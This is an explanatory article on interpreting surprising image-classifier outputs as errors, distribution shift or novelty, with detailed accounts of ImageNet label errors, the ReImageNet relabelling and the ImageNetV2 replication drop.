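# Interpreting unexpected classifications by image recognition systems: error, distribution shift or novelty

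## How a fixed-label classifier answers, and three ways to read a surprising answer

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture one category from a list its makers fixed in advance. This list, the label set, may have two entries (cancer, no cancer) or a thousand (breeds of dog, kinds of vehicle, musical instruments), and the program always picks from it, no matter what the picture shows. Hospitals try out such programs on mammograms, carmakers use them to recognise traffic signs, and online shops can sort product photos with them. Usually the program gives the label anybody would have given, but now and then it gives an unexpected classification, which is a label that an informed observer would not have predicted for that picture.

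People tend to explain these outputs in one of three ways: the program made a mistake, the pictures no longer resemble its training images, or, more rarely, the odd label has drawn attention to something new and useful. How plausible each explanation is depends on how the program produced the label.

### From pixels to a label

Engineers start with a large collection of images that people have labeled. The classifier is usually a neural network, a long series of calculations with adjustable numbers. Its successive layers turn pixel values into features, which are numbers that vary with edges and textures and, in later layers, with shapes typical of the training categories. The last layer combines the features into one raw score for each category, called a logit.

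Logits can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular, so a formula named softmax converts them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_j = \frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

Here $z_j$ is the logit of category $j$, and the sum runs over every category on the list. If the list is cat, dog and truck, and an image gets the logits 1.0, 0.5 and 4.0, the exponentials are 2.72, 1.65 and 54.60, which sum to 58.97. Dividing each by that total gives about 5% for cat, 3% for dog and 93% for truck (these add up to 101% because of rounding), so the output is "truck". As the *Softmax Regression* section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* points out, the category with the highest logit always has the highest probability, so anyone who wants only the top label can skip the softmax.

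Training does need the probabilities, though. For each training image, the engineers compute a penalty called the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the recorded label. In the example, the penalty is 0.08 if the recorded label is "truck" and 3.58 if it is "dog". If it is "dog", the correction raises the dog logit and lowers the truck logit, each in proportion to how far its probability was from the recorded answer. Training consists of repeating these small corrections over the whole collection of images.

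Dive into Deep Learning's *Softmax Regression Implementation* trains a single-layer classifier on 60,000 small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten categories. On 10,000 further pictures, its top-1 accuracy, the share of images whose highest-scoring category matches the recorded label, is about 83%. It classifies trousers, bags and footwear correctly about 90% of the time or better, but shirts only about half the time or less. The most common confusions are all among shirts, T-shirts, pullovers and coats, as anyone who has looked at the pictures would expect. So a wrong label need not be unexpected, as when a shirt is labelled "pullover", though a shirt labelled "ankle boot" would be puzzling.

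Suppose a second image has the logits -7, -7.5 and -4, each exactly 8 lower than in the first example. Subtracting 8 multiplies every exponential by the same factor, which cancels in the division, so the percentages are again 5, 3 and 93. The 93% therefore means that "truck" scores far above "cat" and "dog", but "truck" may still be a poor match for the image. Where several labels may apply to one picture, engineers instead give each label a separate yes-or-no output, computed from its logit $z$ as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. This formula would give "truck" 98% for the first image and 2% for the second.

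The low logits don't prove that the second image isn't a truck. The training penalty depends only on differences between logits, so training with softmax doesn't directly make their overall level meaningful, though some methods for flagging unfamiliar images use that level. Softmax also assumes that every image belongs to exactly one category on the list, but it still produces probabilities for a photograph of a sofa, which belongs to none of them. As Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection*, the underlying problem is that engineers train classifiers to make few errors on familiar images, which is a different task from judging whether an image is familiar.

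Training also tends to raise the percentages without any added evidence. Once a network classifies every training image correctly, multiplying all its logits by a constant greater than 1 lowers the penalty further and pushes the probabilities towards 0 and 1, without changing any label. Checking whether answers given at 93% are right 93% of the time requires new images, and the result applies only to images like those.

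### Four ways for the images to change

A distribution shift is a difference between the population of images a classifier was trained on and the population it is used on. If X is an image and Y is its correct label, the populations can differ in any of three distributions: P(X), how often each sort of image turns up; P(Y), how common each category is; and P(Y|X), how probable each label is as the correct one for a given image.

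**Covariate shift** is a change in P(X) while P(Y|X) stays the same, so the pictures look different but the right label for any given picture does not change. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then given cartoons. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night.

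**Label shift** is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y), the look of each category, stays the same. A developer trains on 1,000 categories with 1,000 images of each, then releases the system into a world where some of those things are everywhere and others are hardly ever in front of a camera. This kind of shift is less innocent than it sounds. Imagine a blurred picture that fits a cat and a dog equally well. Where the two animals are equally common, the chance that it shows a cat is 50%; where nine animals in ten are cats, it is 90%, though no cat looks any different. P(Y|X) has moved as a by-product. (Some papers define label shift with P(Y|X) held constant, which agrees with the textbook version only if images leave no doubt about their labels.)

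**Concept shift** is a change in P(Y|X), which means the same image now has a different correct label. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020) describes health centres that use slightly different grading scales, or that leave the labelling to trainees in one place and senior radiologists in another, so one scan would get two labels. New diagnostic criteria have the same effect. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (Abdelsamea, Anyimadu and colleagues, 2026) ranks concept shift as the most severe form of shift because the relation the network learned no longer holds. Inspecting the images alone may not reveal the change. If everyone agreed tomorrow to call cats "dogs" and dogs "cats", for example, the pictures would stay the same.

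**Semantic shift** occurs when a classifier receives images whose true category is missing from its label set. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, give the example of a fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. P(Y = fox) was zero in training but is above zero in use. Because the classifier has no "fox" label, it will output "cat" or "dog", possibly with 93% confidence.

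The literature uses these terms inconsistently. Tamang and colleagues treat concept shift and semantic shift as the same thing, and Hodge and colleagues count label shift as a kind of semantic shift. The four are worth distinguishing because their remedies differ. For label shift, it is often enough to adjust the outputs to the new frequencies, which takes little computation. For covariate shift, one can retrain with each training image weighted by how much more common its kind is in the new population, though the weight becomes infinite for any kind of image missing from the training set. Concept shift generally calls for new labels. Reweighting can't fix semantic shift, because a classifier whose only labels are "cat" and "dog" still has no label for a fox.

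### Error, shift and novelty answer different questions

The same textbook uses a cat door as its example of a system that nobody updates. The makers train a detector on pictures of cats and dogs, build it into a door meant to admit only cats, and install the door in a customer's home. Suppose this home is at the edge of a forest, and one night the detector labels a pine marten, a tree-climbing relative of the weasel, as "cat" and the door opens.

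The label was an error, because it did not match the animal. It was quite possibly also a case of distribution shift, if the animals that visit a forest house differ from those in the training pictures. The case could involve novelty too. Suppose that naturalists had no record of martens in the district, that the owner sent them the picture because the label was so odd, and that they confirmed the find. The wrong label would then have led to a new and valuable discovery.

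A surprising classification can be an error, a result of distribution shift and a novelty at once, because the terms refer to different things. "Error" means that a single output is wrong by some standard, "distribution shift" means that a change in the population explains a pattern across many outputs, and "novelty" refers to what came of the output afterwards. Distribution shift may be the real cause of a wrong label, but the label is still wrong. A discovery that follows from the label does not make the classifier more accurate.

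People infer distribution shift too easily from a single picture, since a strange image can turn up in any population, including the one that supplied the training set. The marten shows that the label set has a gap, but somebody would have to compare one set of images with another to show that the mix of visitors has changed or that the door now makes errors more often than it did during testing.

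In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tested how many images are needed to identify the type of shift in chest X-rays, mammograms and photographs of the retina. Their method compares a batch of new images with a reference set of up to 2,000, looking at the spread of the classifier's outputs and the spread of general image features from a second network. If either differs by more than chance would allow, the method estimates how common the disease is in the new batch, resamples the reference set to match, and compares again. If the difference in features disappears, the method attributes the shift to a change in prevalence, known as label shift; if it persists, the method attributes it to a change in the images themselves. The method correctly identified a change in prevalence 85% of the time with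 500 new images and 95% of the time with 1,000.

Both comparisons were necessary. Comparing outputs alone detected fewer than 5% of the changes in the proportion of chest X-rays that came from women. The method also cannot distinguish a new scanner from a new group of patients, and because it does not use labels for the new images, it would miss a change in what the labels mean.

Scoring images one at a time does not avoid the problem. Jaziri and colleagues prove that when a detector reduces each image to a single score, quite different populations can produce exactly the same distribution of scores, and no test on those scores can then tell the populations apart.

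### What one should find if a reading is right

If an unexpected classification is an error, informed judges who look at the image will reject the label. Preferably, they should not know which label came from the machine. This is the easiest of the tests to run, but it works less well on ambiguous pictures. If the judges split 60 to 40 between "shirt" and "T-shirt", neither label is clearly wrong.

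If distribution shift explains the errors, the error rate should rise as some measurable change increases and fall when that change is undone. The clearest demonstrations come from researchers who make the change themselves. *Robust vision transformer adaptation for UAV imagery* (2026) reports that accuracy on one dataset of aerial images was 0.981 with clean images and 0.979, 0.947 and 0.735 at three rising levels of simulated distortion. The mildest distortion is a real shift but did almost no harm, so the presence of a shift does not by itself explain a wrong label. At the middle level, the error rate rose from about 2% to about 5%, so roughly a third of the errors would probably have happened without the distortion. To find out whether the distortion caused a particular error, one can remove it from the image and see whether the label changes back.

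Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammogram reader on past cases from five British screening services. The system would have recalled 10.9% of women for further examination when the images came from a newer model of one manufacturer's scanner, compared with 6.3% for an older model. This difference doesn't establish that the newer scanner caused more errors, because a recall is not necessarily an error and women were not randomly assigned to scanners.

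The team then ran the system silently alongside the human readers at two services in London. It recalled 11.3% and 12.3% of women, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. The team attributed this to differences between the 2016 data used to set the system's threshold and the women screened in 2023. After they reset the threshold, the rates were 6.7% and 10.0%. The system's ability to rank cancers above healthy cases hardly changed throughout. However, resetting a threshold compensates for a change without undoing it, so this tested only half of the prediction. Recall also varied a good deal from week to week.

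An earlier simulation in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) comes closer. It imitated a software update that sharpened the images from a mammography scanner, which immediately upset the classifier's balance between cancers caught and healthy women cleared. Realigning the new outputs with the old pattern of outputs restored the balance. This was again a compensation, but here the cause was known for certain. The researchers also tried their classifier on three scanners that were new to it, using a combined measure of cancers caught and healthy women cleared (1 is perfect, 0 is useless). Realignment raised the score from 0.30 to 0.65 on one scanner, but on the other two it stayed at about 0.6 with or without realignment. A new scanner is therefore only a possible explanation for a surprising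 label.

Novelty is harder to establish. The new idea, object or category has to survive a check that does not rely on the classifier, and the classifier's surprising answers have to lead to such finds more often than chance would. People forget the second condition. Suppose an astronomer follows up 1,000 oddly labelled images and confirms 20 uncatalogued objects. If 1,000 images picked at random from the same archive would have yielded 19, the objects are real but the odd labels contributed almost nothing to finding them. Jaziri and colleagues note that some flagged images are corrupted or irrelevant and should be discarded, while others are an opportunity to learn. The flag looks the same in both cases, so an outside check is needed to tell them apart.

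A fourth possibility, which can underlie the other three, is that the benchmark label is wrong. Accuracy counts an output as correct when it matches this label, the category recorded as the right one for a test image. The people who record the labels make mistakes, as they did with part of ImageNet, a well-known collection of test photographs, and a correct output then counts as an error. A batch of careless labels from one new hospital would raise the measured error rate there, and so would look like distribution shift. Researchers can check for this by showing judges both the classifier's label and the benchmark label without revealing which is which. If the judges choose the classifier's label, the benchmark label is the one that needs explaining.

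## ImageNet relabelled: when the benchmark's label is wrong

When researchers publish a new image classifier, they most often report its top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k. This benchmark has 1,000 categories of animals, plants, tools, foods and places, with over a million training images, 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. The test labels are secret, so people normally measure accuracy on the validation images. The organisers of a recognition contest picked the 1,000 categories in 2012 from the full ImageNet, which, according to *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), has over 14 million images in 21,841 categories.

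### How a search query became a label

*Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2024) describes where the labels came from. ImageNet's builders took their categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning, and collected pictures for each category from Flickr and general web searches. They showed each picture to crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, along with the category's definition and a link to Wikipedia. They asked the workers whether the object was in the picture, but not whether another category would fit better.

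An ImageNet label means that a search for the word returned the picture and that people agreed the object was in it. If a photograph shows an ox, a barn and a fence, all of which are ImageNet categories, any of the three could have become its label. People also accept a label more readily when they see no alternative. "Quill" may seem right for something long and feathery until someone suggests "feather boa", which was the correct label for one image in *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020).

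Some labelling problems began with the choice of categories, before anyone looked at a picture. WordNet defines a "tiger cat" as a cat with a striped coat, but the name also refers to several South American wildcats, and a web search for it brings up tigers. The ImageNet category contains all of these animals. OpenCLIP, a program that picks the category name that best fits a picture, classified 24% of the "tiger cat" training images as tigers. Kisel and colleagues consider this a fair estimate because tigers are easy to recognise. "Laptop" and "notebook computer" are separate categories, so a classifier can be marked wrong for choosing the other name.

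The worst cases are among wild animals. Kisel and colleagues had an expert check the validation images in four categories from the weasel family. The label was correct for 68% of the minks, 44% of the weasels, 32% of the polecats and 2% of the black-footed ferrets, which is a single photograph. (Not all the rest were wrong, since 30% of the mink pictures were too unclear to identify.) Most of the other "black-footed ferrets" are domestic ferrets, which have no ImageNet category. For *Bugs in the Data*, Luccioni and Rolnick (2022) worked with ecologists on all 269 wild animal categories and found that 11.5% had unclear definitions and 11.9% overlapped with other categories. The dataset's builders had not consulted any wildlife experts.

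The validation images also differ from the training images, because the builders collected them up to three years later. Most training images in the category "canoe" show canoes, but all the validation images show kayaks. OpenCLIP classified 48% of these correctly when the category's name was "canoe" and 100% when Kisel and colleagues changed the name to "kayak". So an answer counted as an error here could reflect both a wrong label and a distribution shift.

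### Earlier audits

In 2020, Beyer and colleagues tried to correct ImageNet's validation labels by having people compare candidate labels. Six classifiers supplied the candidates. Where all six agreed with the original label, the team kept it, which left 24,889 images to review. Five crowd workers judged each of these, with up to eight candidates on screen at once, and a statistical method gave more weight to the workers who seemed more reliable. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The team dropped the other 3,163 because none of their candidate labels was accepted.

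They then measured multi-label accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if it matches any of an image's labels. The original ImageNet labels, scored as if they were a classifier's answers, reached 90.02%. Two classifiers did slightly better, at 90.54% and 90.55%. One of them had supplied candidate labels, which may have helped it, but the other had not.

The same study found that classifiers were learning biases in the labelling process. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" usually also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A classifier that chose at random among the valid labels would match the ImageNet label 29.9% of the time, but two of the best classifiers matched it 71.1% of the time. Part of this gap may not reflect labelling bias, since the object someone searched for is often the most prominent one. Either way, a classifier can raise its top-1 accuracy by getting better at guessing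 which of several correct labels ImageNet uses.

Two years later, the best classifiers made so few errors that people could look at every one. In *When does dough become a bagel?*, Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues (2022) tested a large Google classifier on 20,000 validation images for which an earlier team had collected multiple labels. Judged against those labels, the classifier seemed to make 676 mistakes. Five reviewers went through them, looked up unfamiliar objects and discussed their disagreements. They accepted "taxi" for one ordinary-looking yellow car because they recognised the city from a bridge in the background and found that its taxis were the same model.

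The reviewers concluded that in 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the classifier's answer was correct or unclear, or the label was wrong. They counted the other 378 as real mistakes and rated about 41% of those as major, meaning obviously wrong to anyone who knows the categories. For example, the classifier had labelled some pieces of dough "jigsaw puzzle". The paper's title refers to a less serious case, in which the classifier answered "bagel" for a picture of an unbaked bagel labelled "dough".

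However, the reviewers only looked at images where the classifier and the label disagreed, so they missed any wrong label that the classifier repeated.

### Sorting the errors automatically

Five people can't review every mistake of several hundred classifiers. Peychev, Müller and colleagues wrote a program to sort them and ran it on 962 classifiers (*Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet*, 2024). For each answer that differs from the ImageNet label, the program goes through the following questions in order and stops at the first "yes".

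1. Does the answer mean the same as the label, or include it? "Tusker", an animal with tusks, is a correct answer for an image labelled "African elephant". The reverse does not hold, because a tusker could be a boar. The program files such cases under class overlap and counts them as correct.
2. Is the answer one of the image's other valid labels? "Barn" is correct for the picture of the ox, the barn and the fence, even if its only ImageNet label is "ox". The fault lies in the missing labels.
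3. Do the answer and a valid label belong to the same group of similar things? The team defined 161 groups of categories that an untrained person might confuse. "Cornet" for a French horn is a fine-grained confusion.
4. Does the picture show something similar to the answer that is missing from the list? The program finds the ten training images that most resemble the picture. If any of them belongs to the same group as the answer, it scores a set of possible names, some on the ImageNet list and some not. If the best name is not on the list, the object is out of vocabulary. One such picture, labelled "coral reef", shows two butterflyfish, and the classifier answered with the name of another fish.
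5. Did the reviewers in the 2022 study mark the picture as an untypical example of its category? One picture shows an odd whistle that a classifier took for perfume.
6. Do the answer and a valid label often occur together in other images? A classifier answered "ski" for a person in a ski mask in front of mountains, with no skis in sight. The program calls this a spurious correlation.

If the answer to all six questions is "no", the program records a model failure. The questions are ordered from the mildest explanation to the most serious, so when an error has two possible explanations, the program always assigns the milder one.

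Missing labels accounted for up to 60% of a classifier's apparent errors. Peychev and colleagues checked the later steps by comparing the program with the five reviewers on the 378 real mistakes. The program found no explanation for 62 mistakes that the reviewers had explained, and it agreed with them on 73.1% of the other 316. Most of this agreement came from fine-grained confusions, where the program matched the reviewers in 192 of 242 cases. It matched them in only 20 of 54 out-of-vocabulary cases and 7 of 52 spurious correlations.

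The program is good at setting aside bad labels and near misses but much less reliable on the stranger answers, where an explanation would be most useful. Its sixth question also provides weak evidence about causes. Skis and ski masks often appear together, but this doesn't prove that the mask or the mountains produced the answer "ski". Removing them from the picture would test that.

### The 2026 relabelling

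In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images from scratch, including those on which classifiers and labels agreed, and called the result ReImageNet. The seven annotators were aged 16 to 50. Some knew a lot about rocks, dogs or cars, but none were experts on the harder categories.

The team divided the 1,000 categories into 97 groups of related ones, so that an annotator could learn a few at a time. Before labelling anything, the annotator looked through the pictures in each category and wrote a definition that fitted them. Sometimes this definition differed from WordNet's. WordNet defines the category "ear", for instance, as a spike of grain, but nearly all its pictures show corn. The annotator then drew a box around each object and gave it one or more labels.

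For each picture, software showed annotators up to five boxes from an object detector and the 20 category names that OpenCLIP ranked highest, with example images of each category. Annotators could accept, change or ignore these suggestions, and were not told which model had made each one. For difficult species they consulted iNaturalist, a website with expert-checked photographs. The team occasionally gave several annotators the same images without telling them, and compared the results.

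The team expected to write the guidelines once but revised them repeatedly. It first asked annotators to label every visible object. Annotators then zoomed in and labelled details such as the wheels of a distant van under a hot-air balloon, even though the wheels were only a few dozen pixels wide and recognisable only from context. The labels depended on how hard each person had looked, so the team changed the rule to cover only objects that stand out at first sight. Other questions came up in the group chat, such as whether a toy gun is a gun and whether an object in a mirror counts, so the team added tags for imitations and reflections.

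Once the guidelines had settled, the annotators began a second pass over the images, this time with suggestions from multimodal models, which take images and text as input and respond in text. That pass was unfinished when the paper came out, but the team expected it to make only minor changes.

To score a classifier, Volkov and colleagues count an answer as correct if it matches any valid label:

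$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|I \setminus N|}\sum_{i \in I \setminus N} \left[\,p_i \in L_i^*\,\right]$$

Here $I$ is the set of images, and the formula leaves out $N$, the images with no object from the list. $p_i$ is the classifier's answer for image $i$, and $L_i^*$ is the set of valid labels for that image, including any synonyms on the list. The square brackets equal 1 if the answer is in that set and 0 otherwise. For a picture of a laptop on a desk, "laptop", "notebook computer" and "desk" all score 1, and "printer" scores 0. Ordinary top-1 accuracy would accept only one object. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues, 2024) also traces this problem in a test set derived from ImageNet.

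According to the new labels, about 12% of the original labels are incorrect. These belong to 1,886 images (3.8%) that contain no object from the list and another 4,150 that contain a listed object, but not the one in the original label. A third of all the images (33.3%) have more than one valid label. For the 1,886 images, no available answer is right, as with the fox shown to a classifier for cats and dogs. But they need not involve any distribution shift, because the training images came from the same kind of search and probably include similar cases.

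The table gives accuracy in per cent for five of the ten models the team tested. GPT-5.4 (from OpenAI) and Qwen3-VL are multimodal models. SigLIP 2 matches pictures to category names, much as OpenCLIP does. EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 are classifiers trained on ImageNet's own labels. The first two columns of figures cover the same 48,114 images, and the last two cover only images whose old label the annotators rejected.

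| Model | Old labels | New labels | Old label rejected, one valid label | Old label rejected, several valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54 | 77.64 | 46.11 | 40.16 |
| Qwen3-VL | 70.95 | 77.04 | 45.71 | 44.05 |
| SigLIP 2 (largest) | 86.74 | 88.99 | 42.60 | 35.26 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07 | 88.23 | 36.74 | 28.70 |
| EVA-02 | 91.33 | 91.38 | 35.58 | 29.78 |

### Why some models gain and others don't

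GPT-5.4 gains five points from the new labels, while EVA-02 gains almost nothing. This is partly because GPT-5.4 had more apparent errors to begin with, and so had more to gain. The new labels also turned many of EVA-02's answers that had counted as correct into errors.

An earlier study by much the same team, *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), makes it possible to count both effects. It used new labels for 31,250 images, leaving out most wild animals. For EVA-02, 5.7% of the images went from wrong to correct and 5.8% went from correct to wrong, so its accuracy hardly moved. For GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, 9.6% went from wrong to correct and only 3.6% went the other way. (These gains are somewhat generous, because in that study any answer counted as correct if the picture showed nothing on the list.)

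The losses come from pictures where the model had given the label that the annotators later rejected. The figures imply that EVA-02 had done so for about 61% of the pictures with a rejected label, and GPT-4o for about 38%. The most likely reason for the difference is that EVA-02 was trained on images with the same kinds of wrong label. If many domestic ferrets in the training set are labelled "polecat", a classifier that calls a domestic ferret a polecat is reproducing the labels it was trained on.

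Training on bad labels can't explain everything. Some pictures are confusing, and the same resemblance may mislead the search engine, the crowd workers and the model. GPT-4o's 38% gives a rough idea of how often this happens, but its training data may have included ImageNet too.

The gap between GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 also depends on how the team put the question. EVA-02 can only answer with one of the 1,000 categories. GPT-5.4 answered in its own words without seeing the list, and another program chose the category with the closest name. Kisel and colleagues tried several formats with GPT-4o. On the old labels, it scored 70.9% when it answered freely and 76.4% when it had the full list, with the same program matching any answers that were not on the list to a category.

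With only four options to choose from, the model scored 99.6% on a sample of 625 images when the wrong options were random, and 90.7% when they were categories that EVA-02 tends to confuse with the right one. An accuracy figure for a multimodal model therefore means little unless the test format is also reported.

### When the old label was wrong

The ranking of the models is nearly reversed on the 4,150 images with a rejected label and at least one valid label. GPT-5.4 gives a valid answer for 46% of those with one valid label, compared with 36% for EVA-02. No model does well on these images, partly because many are hard. A clear picture of a single common object was less likely to be mislabelled.

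Some apparent errors are really correct answers to badly labelled images. EVA-02 gave a valid answer for about 1,400 of the 4,150 images, and the old labels counted all of those answers as errors. It had about 4,170 apparent errors in total, so at least a third of them were right. For GPT-5.4 the same calculation gives about 1,830 out of 13,200, or 14%. Bad labels account for a larger share of a better classifier's apparent errors because it makes fewer real ones. An unexpected classification from a very accurate classifier on a benchmark is therefore a reason to check the label before looking for a deeper explanation.

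### How reliable are the new labels?

All this assumes that the annotators were right, but Kisel and colleagues found that they often were not. They selected images whose original label the annotators had rejected and for which GPT-4o's answer differed from the new labels. The annotators then saw the original label, the new labels, GPT-4o's answer and a SigLIP 2 model's answer for each image, in random order and without knowing which was which.

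The annotators adopted GPT-4o's answer, or added it to their own, for 52.6% of the disputed images with one label and 49.5% of those with several. For the disputed images with one label, they judged about half of their own earlier corrections completely wrong. These were the hardest images in the collection, so the error rate over the whole set must be much lower. Checking against the model's answers clearly helped, but the model alone would not have been enough, since the annotators rejected about half of its answers.

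Volkov and colleagues acknowledge that the suggestions could also have nudged the annotators towards the models' answers. This matters because multimodal models gained the most from the new labels, and the second pass uses suggestions from such models. Hiding the source of a suggestion keeps annotators from deferring to a famous name, but a wrong suggestion can still persuade them. One could measure this by mixing in plausible wrong suggestions and counting how many the annotators accept, but neither paper reports doing so.

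The best evidence against a large effect comes from images of the weasel family, which were relabelled by a species expert who should have been harder to sway. On 159 of those images, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 64% with the old labels to 84% with the expert's, while EVA-02's rose from 74% to 81%, the same pattern as in the main study. However, the sample is small, and the team had renamed the "black-footed ferret" category "domestic ferret", which helps models that use category names.

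Relabelling is also limited by the annotators' expertise. Volkov and colleagues' annotators changed one label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", another desert snake that looks nearly identical to a layperson. They could be confident only because an image search led them to the photographer, a wildlife biologist in Utah. Most pictures can't be traced this way. All the annotators also came from Europe, and a mistake in one of their shared definitions would affect every image in that category. The 12% figure is therefore least certain for animals, where the old labels were also least accurate.

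Disagreement between earlier audits is another reason for caution. In 2024, Kisel and colleagues found that 57% of the validation images had been reviewed by at least two studies, but that those studies all agreed on the labels for only 33% of the full set. The share of images with several valid labels ranges from 11% to 22% in four earlier audits, compared with 33.3% in ReImageNet. Much of this variation depends on how small an object can be and still get a label.

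It is also easier to name any one of several objects than a particular one. On images with several valid labels, EVA-02 gave a valid answer 91% of the time but named the largest object only 59% of the time. Accuracy still hardly rises with the number of valid labels. GPT-5.4 scores 77.9% on images with one label and 79.0% on those with six or more, and EVA-02 scores 91.5% and 92.3%. Images with many labels tend to be cluttered, which makes them harder, and this may roughly cancel out the advantage of accepting any valid label.

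For a stricter test, Volkov and colleagues cut the images into 38,628 pieces with exactly one labelled object in each, so that only one answer was right, apart from synonyms. EVA-02's accuracy fell from 91.4% on whole images to 77.8%, slightly below the largest SigLIP 2 model, which fell from 89.0% to 78.9%. Cropping itself caused some of the fall, because it removes the surroundings and leaves pictures unlike the ones EVA-02 trained on. But EVA-02 also lost its lead, so at least part of that lead depends on something other than recognising the object.

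## ImageNet collected a second time: how much of the accuracy drop is distribution shift

Relabelling ImageNet corrects the answers but keeps the same 50,000 pictures, which researchers had used for years to compare classifiers. To find out whether the scores would hold on new pictures, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a second test set, following the original collection process as closely as they could. Their set, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 images, ten for each category. Every classifier they tried did worse on it, typically by 11 to 14 percentage points. The classifier that scored best on the old images fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Its top-five accuracy, which counts an answer as correct if the label is among the five highest-scoring categories, fell from 96% to 90%, a drop equal to about five years of progress.

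### How the team rebuilt the test set

The team searched Flickr as ImageNet's builders had, considering only photographs uploaded at around the same time as the originals. It then gave crowd workers instructions based on the original ones. A worker saw a grid of 48 pictures for one category and selected those that showed the object. At least ten workers judged each picture. A picture's selection frequency is the share of workers who selected it for its category, so a picture that nine out of ten workers selected has a selection frequency of 0.9.

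Each grid also contained a few of the old validation images, so the team could measure their selection frequency in the same way, and it averaged 0.71. The team then chose new images to match the distribution of selection frequencies among the old ones in each category. For example, if 40% of the old goldfish pictures had a selection frequency between 0.6 and 0.8, four of the ten new goldfish pictures would come from that range. Finally, the team checked the set by hand and removed mislabeled pictures. The new images had an average selection frequency of 0.73, so by this measure they were, if anything, slightly clearer than the old ones.

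### Chance, overfitting or different pictures

Recht and colleagues divided the drop into three parts. Written in terms of accuracy, the division is

$$A_S - A_{S'} = (A_S - A_D) + (A_D - A_{D'}) + (A_{D'} - A_{S'})$$

Here $S$ and $S'$ are the old and new test sets, and $D$ and $D'$ are the populations of images they came from. The last part is random sampling error. With 10,000 images, it changes the measured accuracy by at most about one point either way (with 95% confidence), so it cannot explain a drop of 11 points.

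The first part is overfitting to the old test set. For years, researchers had tried out many designs on the same images and kept the ones that scored well, so some of the winners may have owed their scores to quirks of those images. Later classifiers should have benefited most from this, and should then lose part of their lead on new images. In fact their lead grew slightly. The accuracies, in per cent, lie close to the line

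$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11 \cdot \text{acc}_{\text{old}} - 20.2$$

A classifier that was 10 points ahead on the old images was about 11 points ahead on the new ones, and the ranking hardly changed. Recht and colleagues point out that this does not rule out every kind of overfitting. If repeated testing had inflated all the old scores by the same amount, the line relating new accuracy to old accuracy would have the same slope.

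That leaves the middle part, a difference between the two populations. To see how much the choice of pictures affected the scores, the team built two more test sets from the same Flickr candidates.

| How the team chose ten images per category | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the old images (ImageNetV2) | 0.73 | -11.8 points |
| At random from those with 0.7 or more | 0.85 | -3.2 points |
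| Those with the highest selection frequency | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

All three sets came from the same website, and the team had checked the labels in each. Yet average accuracy varied by 14 points across the sets, about as much as the accuracy of nearly all the networks tested varied from best to worst.

Recht and colleagues concluded that the images in ImageNetV2 are slightly harder. They showed with a simple model that this could also produce the straight line. Suppose each classifier has a skill $s$, and the difficulty of the images in a test set follows a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Under their assumptions, accuracy is

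$$\alpha = \Phi\left(\frac{s-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+1}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If only the mean difficulty rises, the number inside the brackets falls by the same amount for every classifier. The fall from 82.9% to 72.2% corresponds to a decrease of 0.36. Applied to AlexNet, a much older network that scored 56.5% on the old images, the same decrease predicts 42% on the new ones, and its actual score was 44%. So one change in difficulty accounts fairly well for both ends of the range, although the team offered the model only as an illustration.

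However, calling the new images "harder" explains little if it only means that classifiers do worse on them. Selection frequency was the only measure of difficulty that did not depend on classifiers, and it showed no increase in difficulty.

### Why matching the votes did not match the images

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to the matching step. Ten votes give only a rough estimate of an image's true acceptance rate, the share of all possible workers who would accept its label. How to interpret that estimate depends on where the image came from.

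Take an invented example in which every image has a true rate of either 0.6 or 0.9, and 8 of 10 workers accept a certain image. The chance of exactly eight acceptances is

$$45 \times 0.6^8 \times 0.4^2 \approx 0.121 \quad\text{or}\quad 45 \times 0.9^8 \times 0.1^2 \approx 0.194$$

depending on which kind of image it is. If the two kinds are equally common in the pool, the image has a 61.6% chance of being a 0.9 image, and its expected true rate is 0.616 × 0.9 + 0.384 × 0.6, or about 0.78. If 80% of the pool has a true rate of 0.6, the chance of its being a 0.9 image falls to 28.6%, and its expected true rate is only about 0.69. The votes are identical in both cases.

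The old images resemble the first pool, because ImageNet's builders had already discarded pictures that too few workers accepted. The Flickr candidates had not been filtered this way, so they resemble the second. When the team paired an old image and a new one that each had eight votes out of ten, the new one had probably been luckier with its voters. The errors in the votes were random but did not cancel out, because among the Flickr candidates with that score, lucky images outnumbered unlucky ones.

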